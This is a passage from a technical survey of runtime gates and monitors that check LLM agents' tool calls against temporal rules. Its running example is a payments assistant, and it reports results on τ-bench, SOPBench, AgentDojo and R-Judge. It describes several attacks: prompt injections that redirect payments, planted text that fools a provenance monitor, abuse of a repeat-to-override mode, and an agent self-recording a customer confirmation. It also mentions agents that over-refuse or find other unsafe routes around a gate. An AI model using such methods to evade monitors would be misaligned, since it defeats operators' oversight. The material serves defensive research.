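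The explanation in step 4 influences what the model does next. In ContrAgent, the gate built by Xiao and colleagues, the explanation names the rule, gives a short reason and, where possible, states the required next action. An agent that tries to issue a refund too early might get the instruction "call check_policy first". Operators can also configure a rule so that the gate substitutes a safe alternative or refers the call to a person.

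### Regenerating a call until it complies

Agent-C intervenes earlier than most gates, while the model is still writing the call. Its rule language has five templates, called Forall, Exists, Before, After and Seq. R1 fits the third:

Before(send_money(payee = p), True, approve(payee = q), p == q)

Here "True" means that the rule covers every payment, whatever its arguments. The software translates the rule into first-order logic, in which t and t′ are positions in the trace:

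∀t (tool(t) = send_money → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = approve ∧ payee(t′) = payee(t)))

For each proposed call, Agent-C combines the rules with a list of facts about the trace, including the new call. It then uses an SMT solver to check whether any finite continuation satisfies them all. If none does, the violation is permanent by definition. At e5, the first five positions are fixed and none contains an approval of B, so no continuation can satisfy the rules. Because the solver checks all the rules together, it can also detect conflicts that separate monitors miss, such as one rule requiring a receipt that another forbids.

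How Agent-C retries a rejected tool call depends on whether the model's weights are open. If they are, Agent-C deletes the text of the call back to the tool's name and samples again, penalizing the choice that failed. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so for those models Agent-C discards the whole call and queries the model again with the full prompt. If every attempt fails, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt and the session continues.

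Xiao and colleagues write that Agent-C relies on control over individual tokens, but the second method gives the same guarantee without it. With the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks under the second method (36.5%, compared with 42.1% under the first) and wrote more tokens per step (about 600, compared with 359).

Unlike a plain refusal, regeneration risks replacing the rejected call with one that the rules allow but the user never asked for. If the software rejects B as the payee and samples again, the model could propose paying the 40 to A, which R1 allows. A message that B lacks approval would at least point the model towards asking the user.

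Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a shop's or an airline's written policy. They used its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and added 17 adversarial tasks to each set, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the share of sessions that conformed to the policy rose from 77.4% to 100%. Utility, the share of tasks the agent completes without breaking the policy, rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

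The 77.4% mixes ordinary and adversarial sessions. The table shows the ordinary ones separately. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row.

| Agent and tasks | Conformance without gate | Utility without gate | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
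| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Claude's utility in these rows, weighted by the number of tasks, averages about 66% without the gate and 69% with it. Both are lower than the headline figures, but the gain is still about three percentage points. The gate made a larger difference in the adversarial retail sessions, where Claude alone followed the policy in 4 of 17 and completed the harmful request in 5. In one task, the customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original payment method, and Claude tried to issue it even though its instructions contained the policy.

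Weaker models gained more. On retail tasks, Agent-C raised the utility of Qwen3-32B from 25.5% to 53.3%. Utility was 37.4% with AgentSpec, a gate whose rules pair a trigger and a test with a response, and 9.6% with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call. On airline tasks, utility was slightly higher with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%), but the agent broke the policy in about a fifth of sessions with AgentSpec. Agent-C's solver and repeated sampling also add time. An ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without a gate.

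Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally satisfies the written rules, so full conformance is expected. The utility figures are the informative experimental result.

The theorem covers only sessions that end normally, so it excludes some sessions that violate R4. R4's formula in Agent-C uses the After template, and the gate allows a payment because a receipt may still follow. If the model then writes a closing message without sending the receipt, the solver finds that the trace cannot end there, and the session stops in an error state. The payee has the money but no receipt, an outcome that a gate cannot prevent, according to Ray's theorem.

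The proof also depends on how approvals enter the trace. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool, action_confirmed, that records it. The agent calls this tool itself, so it could record a confirmation that the customer never gave, and every rule that depends on the confirmation would then hold. For R1, the operator should take approvals directly from the user interface.

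### Warning the agent or ending the session

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, gates only on rules that a prefix can permanently violate, which for the payments assistant means R1, R2 and R3. It checks R4 after the session. The operator assigns each rule a severity that determines the response to a violation:

- Tolerate: the software logs a warning and runs the call.
- Block-and-warn: the software blocks the call and warns the agent. If the agent's very next call is identical, the software treats it as a deliberate override and runs it.
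- Soft-block: the software blocks the call and returns an error. After a set number of blocked attempts, it ends the session.
- Hard stop: the software blocks the call and ends the session at once.

Block-and-warn redirects the agent but doesn't enforce the rule. If the assistant proposes the payment to B twice in a row, B gets the money. An attacker who knew this could write "if a call is refused, repeat it" in an email that the assistant reads. The mode suits rules that guide an agent towards good procedure, but not R1.

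Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools performed simple arithmetic and had uninformative names such as tool_a, so the models could not guess the right order. They ran each model 360 times in each of three settings. In the soft-block setting, the third violation of the same rule ended the run. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a trace satisfies, from 0 to 1.

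| Model | Compliance: no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
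| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance in five of the seven models, but it also reduced the share of correct answers in five of the seven. The average share of correct answers still rose by 1.9 percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Qwen3.5-397B, which had answered almost everything correctly, lost nearly 15 points.

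Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but their scores show it was worst for three on compliance and for five on correct answers. They attribute its poor results to forced termination, which leaves an agent no chance to recover from a mistake. For the payments assistant, enforcing R1 this way could also cause a violation of R4. If the software ended the session over the attempted payment to B at e5, nobody would send A the receipt for e4.

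The models rarely used the override, repeating a blocked call in about 2.4% of roughly 135,000 interventions. However, a single model accounted for most of the interventions, and none of the tasks contained an attacker. Most of the lost compliance came from calls made in the wrong order.

Developers can also use the same rules to train an agent. Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as half of the reward in reinforcement learning for a small model, Qwen3-4B. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%, while its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The trained agent still breaks about a fifth of the weighted rules, so it needs a gate for irreversible actions, but the gate would refuse fewer of its calls.

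### Separating the agent's duties from its surroundings

ContrAgent writes each rule as a contract with two LTLf formulas. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must do, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do. For R1, the assumption could be that every approval comes from the logged-in user, and the guarantee could be that the assistant pays only approved payees. A session satisfies the contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true.

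During a session, a contract has one of three values:

- Idle: the assumption is permanently violated.
- Fail: the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not.
- Active: neither has happened, though the agent may still owe an action.

An operator who reviews a failed session can then see whether the agent or its surroundings broke the contract. But once the assumption is false, the contract lets the agent do anything, so an attacker who forged an approval would release the assistant from R1. ContrAgent's live gate therefore also rejects events that permanently violate an assumption. It can withhold the forged approval from the agent. It can also withhold a tool's result, but only after the tool has run.

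If a guarantee requires the agent to send a receipt as its next action after each payment, ContrAgent prompts it to do so as soon as a payment goes through, before the agent has made a mistake.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which has customer-service procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, with 40 tasks in each domain. Each procedure permits some requests and forbids others. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that end without the forbidden action.

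| Setup | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

ContrAgent raises safety from 32% to 98% compared with an agent that never received the procedure. An operator would normally put the procedure in the prompt, which already gives 94%. Compared with prompting, the gate's main benefit is that the agent completes far more of the permitted tasks. Prompted agents tended to refuse too much, especially under long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the gated agent completed all of them.

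A weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, often ignored the procedure in its prompt, and safety under prompting fell to 45%. With ContrAgent it stayed at 98%, since the gate's verdict does not depend on the model. Success, which does depend on the model, fell from 90% to 68%. Even the stronger agent sometimes responded badly to a refusal. In healthcare, its success fell from 90% to 83% because it did not try again after receiving the explanation, although it could have.

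Two of the three researchers, Xiao and Liu, work at Sponsio Labs, the company behind the open-source software that ContrAgent is based on. The researchers also built the contracts from the same published procedures that define which SOPBench tasks are permitted. As with Agent-C, high safety on these tasks mostly confirms that the software applies its rules. It gives little evidence of how well an operator could write rules for a policy that nobody had already organised into a tree of constraints.

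The rules' coverage looks worse on recorded sessions. When Xiao and colleagues replayed unsafe SOPBench runs, the contracts caught 54.7% of the 95 runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 75.1% overall. If the live gate had caught 54.7% of violations, safety would have risen from 32% to about 69%, not 98%. The recorded runs probably contain kinds of violation that the live tasks did not produce.

A conformance score can also change greatly with the choice of rules. Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and used them to score recorded sessions. They counted a task as reliable if four attempts all succeeded without a violation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed no task reliably in any of the three domains, although its scores were between 25% and 60% on outcomes alone. Nearly all its successful sessions broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling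 a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of reliable tasks rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

### When does blocking help the agent finish?

Reddy and colleagues found a case in which blocking tool calls raised an agent's task success, even though every refusal takes away an option. They worked with the airline tasks of τ²-bench, whose tools carry out any well-formed call even if the airline's policy forbids it. An agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error message, reports that it has finished, and leaves the database in the wrong state. In 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error. A gate refuses the forbidden call while the agent can still change course.

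They wrote four gates as short Python functions that read the proposed call and the database:

- Block a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments permit it.
- Block baggage changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy.
- Block any change to the number of passengers.
- Block changes to a record that the agent has not read in this session.

Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked a call, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

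The cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Only 5% of another gate's blocks were correct, so an operator should check each rule's accuracy separately. The cancellation gate needs no memory of the session because everything it checks is in the database. Only the last of the four gates enforces a rule about order. The experiment is therefore good evidence for checking calls in ordinary code before they run, but it hardly tests temporal rules.

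GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still made forbidden calls, and the same gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, Reddy and colleagues ran this test only once, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 percentage points. The gates added little in the retail domain, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. A gate for R1 would likewise add little if the payments assistant's bank already rejected transfers to unapproved payees.

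By contrast, Dantas and colleagues' survey describes a τ-bench study in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". They note that the finding rests on one study, and they give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

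Coverage may explain part of the difference from the results of Kamath et al. and Reddy et al. If the payments assistant also had a tool for scheduling future transfers, and the atom "send" did not cover it, the assistant could respond to a refusal at e5 by scheduling a transfer to B for the next morning. The gate would have blocked one unsafe action without preventing a bad outcome. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because Agent-C blocked every violation of its rules and still left more than half of the airline tasks unfinished.

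A gate can also refuse a step that the user's request requires but the rules do not cover. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model for such cases. At the start of a session, one model turns the user's request into a list of permissions, which state the allowed tools, the source of each argument, the stage of the work and a budget. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list. If a call needs a permission that is not on the list, a second model, separate from the agent, decides whether the user's request justifies adding it.

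On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max as the agent, this reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to 0% and lowered task completion by 2.0 percentage points in sessions without an attack. The sessions took 1.63 times as long. However, some permissions again depend on a model's judgement. That may be acceptable for an extra file search, but an operator would not want a model to be able to raise the limit in R2.

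### What the rule languages can express

The systems also differ in which rules an operator can write. The gates FORGE and PCAS both use Datalog, a logical query language for databases, and appear to be two names for one system by Palumbo and colleagues. Progent controls the privileges of an agent's tools. The entries for AgentSpec, Progent and FORGE follow the descriptions by Xiao and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues, and Elkoussy and Perez.

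| System | Earlier events | Data | Response obligations | Form of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Only through the current context | Current context, but not the tools' database | No | Trigger, test and response |
| Progent | Only when a model updates the rules | Privileges and data flow | No | Permissions |
| FORGE / PCAS | Yes | Yes, through queries | No | Datalog |
| Gates by Reddy and colleagues | In one rule of four | Current call and database | No | Python code |
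| Agent-C | Yes | Arguments, results and database | Checks when the agent tries to finish | First-order logic |
| AgentLTL | Yes | Any value in the trace | Checks after the session | First-order temporal logic |
| ContrAgent | Yes | Fixed tests and counters | Reminds the agent, then records a failure | LTLf |

A Datalog policy can require that an approval came before a payment, so it can state R1. Xiao and colleagues point out that it cannot require a follow-up action, so it cannot state R4. This makes little difference to blocking, since no gate can enforce R4 anyway, but the operator can no longer use the policy to check at the end whether the follow-up happened or to remind the agent to do it.

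Rules written in LTLf or first-order logic have a formal semantics, which settles what each rule means and lets software search for contradictions before the first session starts. Xiao and colleagues mention Invariant Guardrails, a product that matches patterns such as one call followed by another but has no formal semantics and does not check for conflicting rules.

Agent-C, AgentLTL and ContrAgent can all state R3 and R4, but the data in R1 and the sums in R2 cause difficulties. ContrAgent's formulas have no quantifiers. One of its tests compares an argument with a single stored value, so, like a one-register automaton, it can handle one approved payee but not a growing list. Its counters suit R2 better, though the operator would have to add one that keeps a total for each payee. Agent-C states R1 directly but cannot add up amounts across events, so R2 needs a function from the tool's developer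 that looks up the total already paid. It also has no "next" operator, so it cannot require a receipt immediately after a payment. AgentLTL has both "next" and quantifiers. For R2, it lets the operator write the test as ordinary code, but the operator then has to check that code by hand.

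## How well do such rules detect recorded attacks?

Researchers can test a monitor without running an agent by feeding it recorded traces. Several public benchmarks include such traces, with labels for the harmful ones. Kekatos and colleagues replayed three of these collections through MonPoly, and Xiao and colleagues replayed two of them through ContrAgent. Replay takes few resources and is repeatable, but it tests a monitor only on what agents did when nothing blocked their calls.

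### The recordings

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the largest collection, with about 36,700 runs. It simulates four settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an office with email and calendars. After an attacked run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to determine whether the attacker succeeded.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 483 generated chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does visible harm. The attacker writes to the agent as its user, for example from a compromised account. Software constructed the earlier steps of each chain, so they do not show what a live agent chose to do.

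*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 short agent records, which human annotators labelled safe or unsafe. Both replay studies used a version with 571 records, 301 of them unsafe.

These recordings involve older models. The detailed AgentDojo results below are for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, planned the STAC chains, and most R-Judge records come from datasets from 2023 and 2024.

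### Five rules and almost no approvals

Kekatos and colleagues wrote one rule for each of their five classes of risky action. Each rule requires an earlier approval, as R1 does. For destructive actions, it is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)).

The table shows how often at least one of the five rules fired.

| Recordings | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
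| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, last call of the chain | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

With only 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. Across 22 models in AgentDojo, the rules detected between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks, with false-alarm rates between 16.7% and 34.8%.

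The rules mostly detect risky action types rather than missing approvals. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so "O approved(a)" is always false and the rule becomes a ban on every destructive action. A list of forbidden tools would give the same verdicts without any memory of the session. Approvals are also rare in the other collections, appearing in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three collections includes real timestamps, so they cannot be used to test rules under which approvals expire.

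The results for AgentDojo's four settings show why a ban on action types works poorly.

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The rules flag almost everything in banking because attackers and users both want to move money. They miss most attacks in travel.

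STAC's chains are meant to look harmful only as complete sequences, but the five rules flagged 71.8% of them from the type of the last call. The collection has no harmless chains, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms this would cause. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the 136 misses to last calls outside the five classes, such as changes to a calendar. But at least one miss, the deletion session described earlier, occurred because the monitor counted the agent's own request for confirmation as an approval.

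Kekatos and colleagues consider the five rules suitable for choosing sessions for human review, but not for blocking calls. Even review could take a lot of work. If attacks succeeded in 1% of 10,000 sessions and the AgentDojo rates applied, the rules would flag 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 harmless sessions, so a reviewer would read about 42 flagged sessions for each attack found.

### Does the warning come in time?

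In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, with a median lead of one tool call. In 17.7%, a rule first fired at that call, and in 29.9% no rule fired. In STAC, a rule fired before the last call in only 11.8% of chains, since the earlier calls are meant to look harmless.

The 52.4% probably includes false alarms that happened to come before an attack. For example, if the user asks the assistant to pay a bill and an email then tricks it into paying an attacker, the legitimate payment triggers the first alarm.

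A gate can also act on an alarm raised at the harmful call. The early alarms are harder to interpret, because the rest of the session might have gone differently if a gate had blocked the user's own payment.

### A payee from earlier account data

The two banking runs from the first section, one legitimate and one attacked, show how a rule can use more of the trace. Kekatos and colleagues replace the approval in R1 with a condition on provenance, the record of where a value came from:

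G ∀p (send(p) → O known(p))

A payee is known if it has already appeared as a sender or recipient in account data.

| Event | Known payees in the legitimate run | Known payees in the attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | none | none |
| get_transactions | the supplier | the supplier |
| send_money | the supplier, so the payment passes | the supplier, but the money goes to the attacker, so the rule fires |

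The rule can separate the two runs because the attacker's account number appears only in an email.

On GPT-4o's banking runs, the generic rule for moving money flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs (44.0%) and 456 of 576 successful attacks (79.2%). The known-payee rule flagged 6 of the harmless runs (24.0%) and 403 of the attacks (70.0%). The 53 additional attacks it missed sent money only to accounts that already counted as known.

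The detection rate divided by the false alarm rate rose from 1.80 to 2.92, so an alarm became better evidence of an attack. Because 25 harmless runs is a small sample, Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 harmless runs from all the recorded models. The new rule removed 75 false alarms there, which confirms that the reduction is not specific to GPT-4o. It could not have added any, because it fires only on payments that the generic rule also flags.

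A similar rule for email requires the recipient to have appeared earlier in a contact or participant field. In the office setting, it reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. These comparisons are for single rules. When both new rules replaced their generic versions, the full set still flagged 24.2% of harmless runs across the four settings, down from 29.0%.

A payee can also be known without being approved. The user may have paid B last year but not want to pay B today, so the operator of the payments assistant would still need R1. The known-payee rule is a substitute for R1 on recordings in which nobody could approve anything.

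### When an attacker can write to the trace

The known-payee rule relies on the trace, which includes text written by strangers. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether attackers could exploit this by planting text that named the attacker's account or address in the content of flagged runs. The most effective kinds of text made the payee look known in 94.0% of 403 flagged banking runs and the recipient look known in 99.0% of 203 flagged office runs, which removed the alarms. The agent's recorded actions stayed the same, so the text affected only the monitor's verdicts.

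Planted text can take the form of a tool result, so accepting values only from tool results does not solve the problem. Kekatos and colleagues instead tied each value to a request. A payee counts as known only if a lookup that the agent issued returned it. The planted text was not a response to any such lookup, and its success rate fell to 0% in both settings.

The repair did not worsen the rule's measured performance. In banking, the rule still caught 403 of the 576 successful attacks and still flagged 6 of the 25 harmless runs. The weak and repaired versions therefore perform the same on the original recordings and differ only in the test with planted text.

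The result covers only the tested family of attacks. The repaired rule does not protect against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or has compromised the tool that answers it. An operator must also decide which tools count as lookups. For the payments assistant, the bank's transaction list is a reasonable choice, but a mailbox search is not, because it returns text that strangers wrote.

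Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must require explicit confirmation. They could not test these because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) supports the condition on approvals with a formal analysis of two email agents whose user approves each reply. In the first agent, an approval permits the next message whatever it contains. A planted instruction can therefore make the agent send private data, which uses up the approval, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply. In the second agent, the approval covers only the exact reply, so that attack fails. Dongol proves that the second agent leaks nothing extra to an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who can also time them may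 still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply.

### Approvals need a user who can answer

The approvals might be missing because they are hard to record. As a control, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to ask the customer before it changes anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
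| Runs with an approval before the relevant call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

The relevant call is the harmful step in STAC and the call that changes data in τ-bench. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a monitor that read only tool names would find no approvals there either. Users in τ-bench give approval in their messages, each time replying to an agent message that made no tool call, whereas users in AgentDojo cannot reply to the agent.

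This control cannot measure detection, because τ-bench's runs carry no attack labels. A language model also plays the customers, so the figures do not show how often real customers would approve. False alarms would remain too. About 88.7% of the conversations contain a call that changes data, and in roughly four in ten of those the search found no approval before the call. In some of these cases the agent may have broken the policy, and in others the search may have missed the customer's wording.

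Recording approvals would also do little against STAC's attacks, because the attacker writes as the user and could approve the harmful call. R1 depends on the legitimate user being the one who approves a payee, so software has to verify this before it adds the approval to the trace.

### What a trace should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose a format with twelve fields for each event. The table groups them by their possible use in the payments assistant.

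| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Let an approval expire after 24 hours |
| actor, tool, action | Distinguish the user's approval from a call by the agent |
| object, recipient | Identify the payee in R1 and R2 |
| source, trust_domain | Show whether an account number came from the bank or from an email |
| approval_id | Link a payment to the approval that covers it |
| session_id | Keep totals separate and test whether a contact predates the session |
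| state_before, state_after | Check whether the payment changed the balance |

Existing benchmarks record the tool and action, and often the object or recipient, but not the timestamp, approval_id, session_id, trust_domain or either state field. Software that runs the tools could record all twelve fields at each call with little overhead. But approval_id would stay empty in a benchmark like AgentDojo unless its designers also let the user reply.

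The format has no separate field for an amount, although R2 depends on one and the proposed approvals would name one. An operator would need to add the field or calculate the amount from the two states.

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules with time limits on logs they wrote themselves. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for one made after 48 hours. This confirms that the rule can be written and checked, but not that it would catch attacks.

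### ContrAgent on AgentDojo

Xiao and colleagues tested a different kind of rule by replaying AgentDojo runs from 22 models. ContrAgent blocks a call with outside effects if the call's target came from a tool's output rather than from the user and is not among the legitimate targets for the task. The attack success rate across all models fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false positives on 0.8% of harmless tasks. For GPT-4o under AgentDojo's main attack, the rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%.

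The fall from 18.0% to 5.3% means the rules stopped about 71% of the attacks that had succeeded. This is close to the 70.1% that the five generic rules flagged for GPT-4o, though the two studies used different sets of runs. The false alarm rates differ much more, at 0.8% compared with 29.3%.

The low false alarm rate depends on information that an operator would not normally have. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets from AgentDojo's reference solution for each task and the contents of its simulated environment. This information identifies, for example, the supplier as the correct recipient of an invoice payment. In the payments assistant, the user's approvals under R1 would have to supply this information.

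A second version reduced attack success to 1.7%, but it had learned its rules from the same attacks it was tested on. Xiao and colleagues treat this version as a diagnostic. Of the attacks that the first version missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others made it write something in its reply. In the remaining 18%, the attacker's call used legitimate values, so the rule had no suspicious target to block.

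Xiao and colleagues also compare ContrAgent with AgentDojo's published defences for GPT-4o. One of these, a filter that uses a language model to remove unnecessary tools, had a lower attack success rate than ContrAgent's first version (6.84% against 11.1%) and the same completion rate for harmless tasks (71.8%). The filter added about 500 milliseconds per call, much more than ContrAgent's checks. Kekatos and colleagues decline to make such comparisons because AgentDojo ran its defences with live agents, which could react to the defences.

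### Why do two studies of R-Judge disagree?

On R-Judge, the five generic rules caught 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6%), and ContrAgent caught about 262 (87.0%). Of the records ContrAgent flagged, 97.0% were unsafe. Its F1 score was 91.8%, compared with 74.45% for GPT-4o, the best judge in Yuan and colleagues' original test.

Kekatos and colleagues say their figure is low because most unsafe cases in the records depend on the meaning of text, as with bad advice or leaked private information, and leave no sign in the sequence of calls. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ContrAgent also checks calls without judging free text, and it did well.

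The composition of R-Judge also counts against this explanation. In 414 of its 569 records, a tool's output contains a planted instruction, and judging by Yuan and colleagues' scores, these records include about 200 of the 300 unsafe cases. The harmful act in such cases is a tool call that a monitor can observe. In one example, a note tells the agent to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock.

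The main difference seems to be where the rules came from. Kekatos and colleagues chose general English verbs for their five classes, without fitting them to any benchmark's tools. Since R-Judge contains almost no approvals, their rules could miss an unsafe record only if its calls matched none of the risky verbs. "Grant" is not among those verbs but is on the list of words that indicate an approval, so a call granting access to a lock could count as an approval instead of a risky action. Only two records contain approvals, so this mistake cannot have suppressed many other alarms, but it shows how general word lists fail on unfamiliar tools.

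Xiao and colleagues derived seven contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks. They credit much of the result to one contract, which requires a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. This requirement closely matches the benchmark's labels. R-Judge's annotators marked a risky action as unsafe if the agent had not asked for confirmation, even when the user had requested the action. In safe records with a planted instruction, the agent typically did not carry it out, so there was no harmful call to flag.

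Even if that contract caught all 200 or so unsafe records with planted instructions, the other contracts must have caught about 60 of the remaining 100. Still, the 87.0% shows what rules can achieve when their author starts from the benchmark's description of its risks. An operator writing rules for one application would know its tools in more detail than Kekatos and colleagues' word lists capture, but would not have a similar description of the coming attacks.

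### What replay cannot show

A recording reliably shows what an agent would do under a gate only up to the first call the gate would have blocked. ContrAgent's scoring counts an attack with a blocked call as stopped and a harmless task with one as failed. Both assumptions can be wrong, since blocked agents sometimes recover, and a few attacks in Ray's live experiments succeeded only with the gate on.

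The attacker in a recording cannot react either. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at new defences. Li and colleagues tested persistent attacks on GPT-4.1 when its prompt told it to weigh harms and benefits before each call. The attacks succeeded in 58.6% of cases at the first attempt and in 86.7% after two more turns. They left tests against monitors of the full action log to future work.

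## What if events are hidden, late or missing?

By Ray's theorem, a gate can enforce R3, but only if it detects that the user has revoked access. A trace can be incomplete for several reasons.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Effects inside a command | The assistant runs a script that contacts the bank | Observe what the command does to files and the network |
| Actions by other agents | A second assistant has already paid A 300 | Share counters, or attach information to messages between agents |
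| Lost or late log entries | A revocation reaches the monitor after the payment | Number the entries and treat gaps as unknown |
| Reasoning | The assistant decides not to send a receipt | None, for rules about events |

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, separates the state of the world from the recorded trace, because the world can change without adding an event to the trace. A safeguard can base its decisions only on what it observes.

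R1 to R4 concern only actions, so checking them doesn't require a record of the assistant's reasoning. The end-of-session check for R4 finds a missing receipt regardless of why it is missing. Checking a rule against choosing a supplier for a bad reason would require recording the reasoning as an event and having a judge interpret it.

### Which verdicts survive a faulty log?

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) describes four kinds of small change that turn the true trace into a faulty log: losing an event, swapping two neighbouring events, replacing an event with another, and repeating an event. A verdict is trustworthy under one of these faults if it is guaranteed to be correct despite the fault. The term comes from *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister), which shows that a verdict that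 is trustworthy under one such fault is also trustworthy under any number of faults of the same kind. Intuitively, one can undo the faults one at a time, and the verdict stays correct at each step.

Applied to the payments assistant, the definition gives different answers for each rule. The table shows whether a reported violation is trustworthy.

| Rule | Lost event | Swapped neighbours | Repeated event |
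|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No, the approval may be missing | No, the approval may have come first | Yes |
| R2 | Yes | Yes | No, the monitor may count a payment twice |
| R3 | Yes | No, the payment may have come first | Yes |
| R4 | No, the receipt may be missing | No, the receipt may have come second | Yes |

If the log contains e2 twice, A's total after e4 appears to be 200 + 200 + 250 = 650, although A has received only 450. If events in the log can be replaced by others, every reported violation is doubtful, because a harmless event could have been recorded as a forbidden payment.

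A verdict of "no violation" can never be trusted if events can get lost, because the missing event may be the payment that broke the rule. The effect of losing a context event depends on which event is lost. A monitor that ignores gaps treats a lost event as one that never happened, so it blocks too much under R1 when an approval is lost and allows too much under R3 when a revocation is lost.

### When a gap may hide a revocation

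Suppose the log contains e1 to e3, followed by a gap, and the assistant then proposes the payment e4. The monitor for R3 now has to track every state that the true trace could have led to, instead of a single state.

| Point in the session | Possible states for R3 |
|---|---|
| After e3 | access not revoked |
| After the gap | access not revoked, or access revoked |
| After e4, if the gate allows it | access not revoked, or payment made after revocation |

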